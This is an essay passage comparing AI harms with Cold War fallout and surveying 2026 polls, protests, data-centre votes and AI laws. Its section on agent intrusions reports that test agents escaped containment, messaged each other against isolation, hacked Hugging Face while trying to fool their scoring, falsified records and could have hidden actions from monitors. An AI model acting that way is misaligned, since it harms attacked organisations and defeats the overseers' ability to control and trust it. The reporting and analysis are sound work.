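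The timing of later treaties supports part of each reading. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 missile agreement when hardly anyone was marching about nuclear weapons, so they did not need a mass movement to reach further deals. But the superpowers' arsenals kept growing under those deals. The big reductions came only after the protests revived in the early 1980s, though they also came as the Cold War was ending, which would probably have led to cuts even without protests.

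## Which AI harms could be measured and traced as fallout was

Fallout gave campaigners unusually good material. The people who collected baby teeth in St. Louis needed no permission from the governments that tested bombs, and strontium-90 could hardly have come from anything else. Fallout was also a by-product of developing weapons, so a rule against it affected the weapon designers' own work. Few AI harms have all of these advantages. Five questions help to show what each one lacks:

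1. Can outsiders measure it?
2. Can it be traced to particular developers?
3. Does it reach ordinary households?
4. Do the people harmed see it as something imposed on them?
5. Would stopping it slow the development of frontier AI, or only move it or tidy it up?

Fallout reached every family that bought milk, and none of them had chosen it. But stopping it mostly moved the tests underground.

### Intrusions by AI agents

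In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that work through long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. It wrote in its technical report of August 2026 that the agents escaped onto the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI knows of no earlier case of AI agents jointly attacking anyone without authorisation.

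OpenAI invited in three outside investigators, two from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring.

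The AI agents' hack of Hugging Face did little damage compared with the alarm it caused. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that the only customer content they had opened was five datasets.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had left behind. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords and learned that it already had, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

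OpenAI could have found out sooner. In late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June staff looked into an alert and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later they found that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they shut it down and fixed it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

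The closest thing to a tooth survey for AI agents comes from Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a web security service and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They linked some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. They did not need access from any developer, but their method only detects agents that used that service, and public records do not always identify the agent. In Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, one entry from October reads "Model and operator unknown".

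The table shows how long some of these events took to become public, counted from the last day of the event or, for the web scans, from the first day with good evidence.

| Event in 2026 | Who found it | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents using the web security service, from 6 March | Transluce | 23 September | 201 days |
| Attempted hack of an Australian health agency's website, 20–21 June | Transluce | 23 September | 94 days |
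| Intrusion at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's responsibility for that intrusion | OpenAI, with help from Hugging Face | 21 July | 8 days |
| A research model reaching the internet during training, 20 September | OpenAI | By 25 September | About 5 days |

The two longest delays are for events that outsiders had to find in old records. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was also slow. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that AI companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

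The Australian case also shows how easily reports can leave an incident's severity unclear. According to Homeland Security News Wire, news emerged on 23 September that an OpenAI model had "hacked into" the government's Medicare portal. That same day, Cable and colleagues described an *attempt* to hack the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. These may be the same episode or two related ones. If they are the same, nobody outside has shown that the agents got in. A week later, the Transluce team's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* described two failed hacking attempts and a lot of aggressive probing, but no case in which agents obtained information that was not already public.

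Nobody has agreed on what to count, either. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company in November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of these cases. All these figures could be correct, because an "incident" might be one odd web request or a three-day attack. Scientists in the 1950s disagreed about what strontium-90 did to people, but they shared a standard measure of it, the strontium unit.

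Outsiders have traced some intrusions to a developer, but the details usually come from the developer itself. In two cases, people could reasonably blame the company that made the model, the firm that ran the test, or both. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that one contractor was involved in incidents at three companies. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes agents that probed the group's site and impersonated its staff in October, during an evaluation that involved another outside firm.

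The organisations attacked did not agree to the intrusions. But the main weakness of the intrusions as a counterpart to fallout is that they have barely affected ordinary households so far, and few parents know what Hugging Face is.

### Deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

Families and states have sued over harm they attribute to chatbots. Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reports that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian boy who died in April 2025 sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. More than 30 lawsuits concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Florida has also sued OpenAI, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls the case the first of its kind led by a state. The complaint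 claims that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people into suicide and helped mass shooters. In October 2026, eight more states alleged that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

These are allegations, and a court may reject them. OpenAI called the Tumbler Ridge shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards.

A saved conversation shows which chatbot someone used and what it wrote to them. This is much better evidence about an individual case than anyone had for a cancer that fallout might have caused. It still does not prove that a person who died by suicide would have lived without the chatbot, because such people have often been unwell for a long time and may have turned to the chatbot for that reason.

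The total is even harder to establish. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Only OpenAI could have produced that estimate, because it holds the conversations. It also does not show how many of those people the chatbot harmed or helped. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, so even if ChatGPT had no effect at all, one would expect:

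800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 suicides a year among its users

The users are not typical of the world's population, so the true number could be quite different. But it is surely large enough to hide several hundred deaths caused by a chatbot, much as ordinary cancers hid those caused by fallout.

Families who sue feel that a company did this to them. Other people may be less sympathetic because the users chose to use the chatbot, whereas nobody chose to drink strontium-90. A remedy would probably involve age checks, better handling of people in crisis, and alerts to parents or the police. These all change the finished product, and a developer could adopt them all without slowing its next model.

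### Data centres

Data centres are visible, and meters record their electricity and water use. A site that draws 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year if it ran constantly at full power. An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the site would use as much electricity as about 830,000 homes. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres of all kinds used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and that their share could reach between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028.

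Frontier AI's share of this is harder to determine. The same buildings store photographs, stream films and run ordinary business software, and an AI developer often rents space from another company. A household's electricity bill depends on fuel prices, the weather and the age of the power lines as well as on new demand. People next door to a site can blame it for the noise, and for the exhaust if it generates its own power. A family 200 miles away whose bill has risen by ten dollars a month has a much weaker case against any particular developer.

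A data centre's water use depends on how it is cooled. Some sites evaporate water to cool their machines, while others recirculate it and may need more electricity. A town that objects to evaporative cooling can get a recirculating system without losing the data centre.

Neighbours are likely to feel that the building has been forced on them, particularly if the council negotiated in secret. In *Strange Stability*, a review of a book on the scientists who advised Cold War governments, Matias (2026) finds similar movements in both periods against dangerous and polluting facilities near people's homes.

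A limit on data centres could slow frontier AI directly, because developers need enormous amounts of computing power to train and run models. But a county that refuses permission mostly sends the project to another county, or to another country with cheap electricity. A rule that makes the owner pay for new power lines deals with the local problem. A national or international cap on computing power would go much further, but people who object to a noisy data centre nearby are not necessarily asking for such a cap.

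### Jobs for young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They do not claim that AI is putting people out of work across the economy, since the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

Their earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It compared young people in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with other workers at the same firms, since a firm's general troubles should affect both groups. It still found a gap between the groups when it left out technology companies.

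There are several rival explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared that November. Technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, and a tax change had made software development more expensive for American firms. When firms cut back, they often stop hiring beginners first. Comparing workers within the same firm accounts for only some of this. A firm that expects a hard year might stop recruiting junior programmers but still replace receptionists who leave, for reasons unrelated to AI.

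The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that it had found no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. That does not contradict a gap among the young. If young people in exposed jobs made up 1 per cent of all workers, a 19 per cent shortfall among them would reduce total employment by about 0.19 per cent, which would be easy to miss in national figures.

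The payroll evidence is good enough to justify concern about beginners' jobs. But it measures a gap in employment, and researchers can only infer AI's share of that gap. Outsiders can do this research without asking an AI developer, but they need a payroll company to share its records.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, tracing it to a developer would be nearly impossible. A firm might use products from three AI companies and hire four fewer graduates, and the four who missed out would not know. Households would feel the loss of jobs, and many people would see it as something done to them, though they might blame the employer as much as the developer. A tax or limit on replacing workers with AI could reduce developers' revenue and so slow their next models. The tax would have to be high, or the limit strict, because investors betting on the distant future also fund those models.

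### AI-made sexual images

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group was already hostile to X, and its estimate depends on how it classified the sample, but anyone could see that there were many such images.

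The Grok images were unusually easy to measure and trace because one company's product made them and one company's website displayed them. When someone runs a free image model on a home computer and shares the result in a private chat, outsiders cannot count it and may not be able to tell which software made it. Victims and schools can report the images they know about, which are probably a small part of the total.

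The person in the picture has no choice. Nobody can dismiss the harm as too small to notice, as Edward Teller did with fallout, and parents can understand it without statistics. In these ways the images resemble fallout more than the other AI harms do.

Sexual deepfakes are also the harm that developers could address with the least effect on frontier AI. A company can block requests to undress real people, and governments can ban apps that do nothing else. After the outcry, xAI restricted what Grok would do with pictures of real people. A model doesn't need to be able to make these images to write software or do scientific research, so even a complete ban on them would not restrict the most capable systems.

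### Does the easy harm have the easy remedy?

The answers below are judgements, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Harm | Can outsiders measure it? | Can it be traced to developers? | Does it reach households? | Do those harmed see it as imposed? | Effect of a remedy on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent intrusions | Partly | Often, with the developer's help | Hardly, so far | Yes | Delays some training, then tidies it |
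| Chatbot deaths and injuries | Single cases, but not the total | To a product, though the cause of death is disputed | Yes, a small number | Families do | Tidies products |
| Data centres | Yes | To a site, less often to one developer | Mainly those nearby | Yes | Moves it, unless the limit is national or wider |
| Young workers' jobs | The gap, but not AI's share of it | No | Yes | Probably, often by employers | Could slow it by cutting revenue |
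| Sexual images | Only the public ones | Yes for a company's own service, rarely for free models | Yes | Yes | Tidies products |

The harms that people can trace most easily may be the ones whose remedies would not affect frontier AI. Sexual images and deaths linked to chatbots fit this pattern. The company is easy to blame because its name is on the product, and it can change the product without changing its research. Job losses are the opposite case, since hardly anyone can trace them but a serious remedy might reduce the money that pays for new models.

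Data centres and agent intrusions do not fit the pattern. People can trace a data centre to an address, and a strict enough limit on data centres would slow frontier AI. Outsiders and developers have traced several intrusions, and some training stopped as a result. The pattern is a poor general rule because it fails in two of the five cases, and the cases were not chosen at random.

It seems to matter more whether the harm comes from building frontier AI or from using the finished product. Developers need data centres to train their models, and the agents escaped while OpenAI was training and testing them. Fallout also came from development, in that case of bombs. Sexual images, chatbot deaths and job losses come mostly from products already on sale, so governments can regulate those products while the next model is in training. Matias describes a Cold War "doctrine of development without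 deployment", which allowed scientists to keep working on weapons that nobody fielded. Rules for AI products could likewise allow companies to keep developing models they haven't released.

Matias would probably object to calling this a failure. He suspects that experts gain money and influence by warning about speculative dangers, and he wants independent checks on AI that people already use. Someone who shares that view can be satisfied with a rule that protects teenagers from chatbots, regardless of its effect on frontier AI. The rule disappoints only people who hoped that anger about chatbots would make superintelligence less likely.

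### The training pauses

The intrusions have interrupted frontier development more clearly than any other harm has. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and of models derived from it. In August it paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

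On 20 September another OpenAI research model escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nobody stopped the run for two hours. The company then stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

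In one respect this is more than the fallout protesters achieved before 1963, because they never stopped a planned American test series. It also happened within weeks, and the intrusions had physically hurt nobody.

But the pauses were short. OpenAI would have lost 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year, if both the August and September pauses had been complete stops, and the August one was not. It began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than eight weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also decided itself when each pause began and ended. Public alarm and official inquiries may have influenced it, but so may the fear of another break-in, its customers' worries and its legal exposure. Its employees would have had good reasons to stop even without outside complaints.

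OpenAI used the September pause to strengthen its defences. It set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, then repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred its research models from the internet before resuming training. METR and Redwood had separately found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

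This resembles moving nuclear tests underground, where the dangerous work continues but better containment keeps the by-product away from other people. Unlike a buried bomb, however, OpenAI's agents looked for a way out, and more capable agents will probably be better at finding one. If containment keeps failing, developers may have to pause more often and for longer, and the intrusions could restrain frontier AI in a way that fallout never restrained weapons. If containment works, governments and the public will have less reason to ask about the work being contained.

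### If something much worse happened

Suppose agents escaped from a test and shut down several hospitals, and patients died. Households would pay attention, and the people harmed would have had no say in the test. Investigators could probably find out whose agents they were, since computers keep detailed records and the Hugging Face case took only days to solve once two companies shared what they knew. Identifying the source would be harder if an unknown person had been running a free model, or if the developer was in a country that refused to cooperate.

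People would then ask why it had happened, and they would probably disagree. This question hardly came up with fallout, because everyone knew why a nuclear explosion produces radioactive debris. The remedy for an AI harm depends largely on the explanation. If the cause was a badly secured computer, developers need better security. If training taught the agents to cheat, developers need to train them differently. If nobody can reliably control systems this capable, the remedy may be to stop building them for a while.

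OpenAI and California already disagree about what caused the Hugging Face attack, even though the stakes were low and the records unusually good. OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent agents with impossible tasks encouraged each other to misbehave. California calls it "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it makes the problem sound less rare and unexpected than OpenAI's explanation suggests.

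OpenAI and its investigators also disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report says they were trying to cheat by finding the answers online. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. This matters for designing the next test, because hiding the answers more carefully would not deter agents trying to tamper with the scoring.

The outside investigation was valuable, but its working conditions were very different from the St. Louis committee's. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which decided which dates and questions they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not examine the company's earlier training incidents or how it had handled the attack. They had about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought, each so long that they relied on AI systems, which they call "often-unreliable",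 for much of the reading. Agents had falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again. They stand by their findings and say they disclosed in the report anything important that OpenAI removed.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, a discussion site, blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes, by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to trace misbehaviour to the training that produced it and judge whether the developer's planned fixes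 would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. By then politicians would probably have settled on their own explanations.

The accident might also have no single starting point. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that harm from AI may look less like a nuclear explosion than a nuclear winter, with disruption spreading through connected systems in uncertain ways. If trading systems, news feeds and power companies all failed in the same week, each developer could truthfully say that somebody else's software was also involved.

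People do not always wait for experts to agree, though. The Japanese petitioners of 1954 and 1955 did not have to settle what had killed the Lucky Dragon's radio operator, because they knew who had exploded the bomb and what they wanted stopped. After an AI disaster, the public might know just as quickly whose system was responsible but find it much harder to agree on what to stop.

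## Public pressure over AI in 2025 and 2026 and what it has won

In August 2023, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The intrusions of summer 2026 could still have enlarged that majority or made people care more about the issue, and pollsters happened to be asking about AI both before and after them.

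### A majority that barely moved

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports the center's February survey of 5,119 adults. YouGov (2026) asked much the same question three times between May and July. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked again in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The last column leaves out people who gave no opinion, because some polls had many of them and others hardly any.

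| Interviews in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February, Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| 9–11 May, YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June, YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| 25–27 July, YouGov | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| 24–28 September, AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

YouGov began its July interviews four days after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. The share who said "too quickly" had fallen by two points since the start of June, which is less than the margin of error. By late September people were also hearing about agents that had probed government websites, but the AP-NORC figure was only one point higher than YouGov's in July. The drop in the last column probably reflects differences in the pollsters' methods, so it is weak evidence that people had relaxed. But nothing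 in these polls suggests that the incidents persuaded anyone new.

They may have frightened people who were already worried, which a question about pace would not detect. Attitudes had also been getting worse for other reasons. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent, returning to its 2023 level. Among adults under 30 it rose from 36 to 47 per cent. But the largest group in YouGov's June poll of 1,604 people, 28 per cent, expected AI to affect their own lives somewhat positively, according to Weimer's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026).

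### What people agree to when pollsters ask

A pause on advanced AI is popular when poll questions describe it favourably. In the summer of 2025, Verasight told 1,509 adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". Sixty-seven per cent were in favour and 16 per cent against (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 2025). That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a slowdown, reported that 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Its pollsters interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

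Neither question mentioned a trade-off. When pollsters do mention one, the answer depends on the wording. In December 2025 about 80 per cent of 1,001 registered voters chose a careful approach to AI over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Three months later, Napolitan News (2026) reported a closer split. Forty-three per cent thought light regulation was the bigger risk, and 33 per cent thought the bigger risk was strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Most people support caution in general terms, but fewer do when told that it might mean losing to China.

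CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether and many wanted to slow it down, yet most also thought America had to develop it faster than China. Similarly, most Americans in the 1950s wanted both sides to stop testing nuclear weapons but did not want the United States to stop alone. None of these AI questions included a pause that China would also observe, so they don't show how many Americans would support one.

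Support for regulation in general is even broader. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 77 per cent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats with the job and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

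### How much they care

Two estimates of how much AI mattered to voters in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 differ widely. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* webinar that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent.

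Both figures can be right, because a voter can call half a dozen issues "major". In the first poll, more people said this about government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Buchanan's figure seems to come from asking people to choose one issue. Similarly, in 1956 people were much more likely to call nuclear testing a major issue if an interviewer suggested it than to bring it up themselves.

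Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, fewer than 1 per cent named technology in May, June and July 2026, and 1 per cent did in August and September. Any effect the summer's incidents had on public priorities was therefore small. But an issue can get a good deal of political attention even when few people name it as the most important problem. Only 1 to 3 per cent named nuclear testing when Gallup asked in 1959, while a moratorium was in force and talks were under way in Geneva.

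When Buchanan's respondents were asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So a politician who wanted to regulate AI could expect approval, though probably not many extra votes.

### Small protests against frontier AI

The groups that want to stop frontier AI itself have stayed small. PauseAI lobbies politicians and holds demonstrations, and it forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike, and Michaël Trazzi went a week without food outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, says turnouts are low because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting",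 according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

Trazzi organised a larger protest, called Stop the AI Race, in San Francisco in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a crowd of between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people outside Anthropic's office. Elmore spoke, as did Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. They asked the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if every other company did the same, a condition that makes the demand more reasonable but harder to fit into a slogan.

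The movement has had to respond to threats and violence linked to people on its fringes. In autumn 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that the authorities linked to a Stop AI activist. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about the risk of extinction from AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. Both groups had condemned violence after the earlier threat, and PauseAI condemned the attack, but some social media users were enthusiastic about it.

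### Large votes against data centres

Opponents of data centres have the numbers that those groups lack. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city, restricted future projects by about two to one. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) calls the vote the first of its kind. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86 to 14 per cent (California Planning & Development Report, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026). Nobody formally campaigned against the ban, and *Governing* reports that the developer of the proposed site had already withdrawn in March.

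On 3 November there were 41 local contests over data centres in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio. Opponents of data centres won all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Mills says that in the other 40, voters approved 27 measures restricting or objecting to data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Other trackers counted slightly differently, and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* mentions one that had 33 restrictions passed or leading on election night.

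Data centres were also an issue in bigger races. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general election advertisements about them, nearly all hostile, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost, had courted the industry and then ordered a pause on data centres before the election. But Democrats were winning almost everywhere, and Wisconsin voters, who strongly opposed data centres, still ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

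Local opposition to data centres seems to be partly about AI. Residents complain of noise, pollution and electricity bills, as they might about any heavy industry. In Buchanan's focus groups, people also called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for spying. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose a local data centre, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes. He thought the practical complaints were reasonable and that a wider unease about AI also contributed.

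### Allies inside the companies

Some of the strongest calls to slow down have come from people who build the systems. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

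Amodei was asking for less than PauseAI does. Outside evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but a company that lets them in has not agreed to stop. An agreement between competitors would slow AI development, but no company can make one alone.

The industry has also funded much of the campaigning on both sides. Public First, which supports stricter rules and has received money from Amodei and Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal rules and has received money from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. That comparison overstates Leading the Future's success, because many of its candidates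 were in safe seats. Two of Public First's winners, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, were lead authors of state AI laws.

### What campaigners asked for and what they got

| Demand | Who made it | Position by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A pause on frontier AI | PauseAI, Stop AI, the San Francisco protesters | No government has ordered one; OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training for days or weeks |
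| A national halt to new data centres | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, in a bill | No law, but dozens of local restrictions |
| Binding safety rules for developers | AI safety groups, state legislators, some companies | State laws in California, Illinois and New York; no federal equivalent |
| Outside checks on developers | Amodei, among others | Promises by companies, and a voluntary accord with the White House |
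| No federal ban on state AI laws | State officials and campaign groups | The Senate rejected a ten-year ban in July 2025 |

The public deserves most of the credit for the local data centre restrictions, because voters passed many of them directly. In Monterey Park the prospect of a vote was enough. The restrictions also threaten planned investment, which no march has done. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, though analysts also expected some projects to move to other states.

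The state laws owed more to legislators and specialists than to public campaigning. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener in 2024, then signed a lighter one in September 2025 that Anthropic had endorsed. That law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law limits how capable a model can be. The polls made it politically safer to pass such laws, but no large public campaign pushed for them, and at least part of the industry could accept the final terms.

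Legislators who write these laws can face well-funded opposition. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the main author of the New York law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Bores lost, even though Public First spent $15 million to help him.

The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws a year before the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents of 2026 could not have influenced the vote. Senators had heard objections from state officials of both parties, who had their own powers to protect. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a poll by the campaign group Demand Progress in which most Democrats and independents wanted Democratic leaders to keep blocking such bans. It appeared that December, after the vote, so it could not have influenced the outcome either.

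The White House accord is the hardest to explain. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He had been dismissing calls for regulation, arguing that America must keep its lead over China.

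Public pressure gave Trump a motive to sign the accord, since the election was five weeks away and 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. But the accord's terms look much more like what the companies had been offering than like anything protesters wanted. Amodei and Altman had both promised outside evaluators two weeks earlier, and the accord contains no pause and no limit on training. The most likely explanation is that public alarm made it useful to sign an accord, and that the companies and officials chose its terms. This remains a guess, because there are no public records of this decision yet like the minutes and memoranda that show what worried Eisenhower in 1958.

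OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses belong mostly to the companies too, since they followed failures of containment.

### After the midterms

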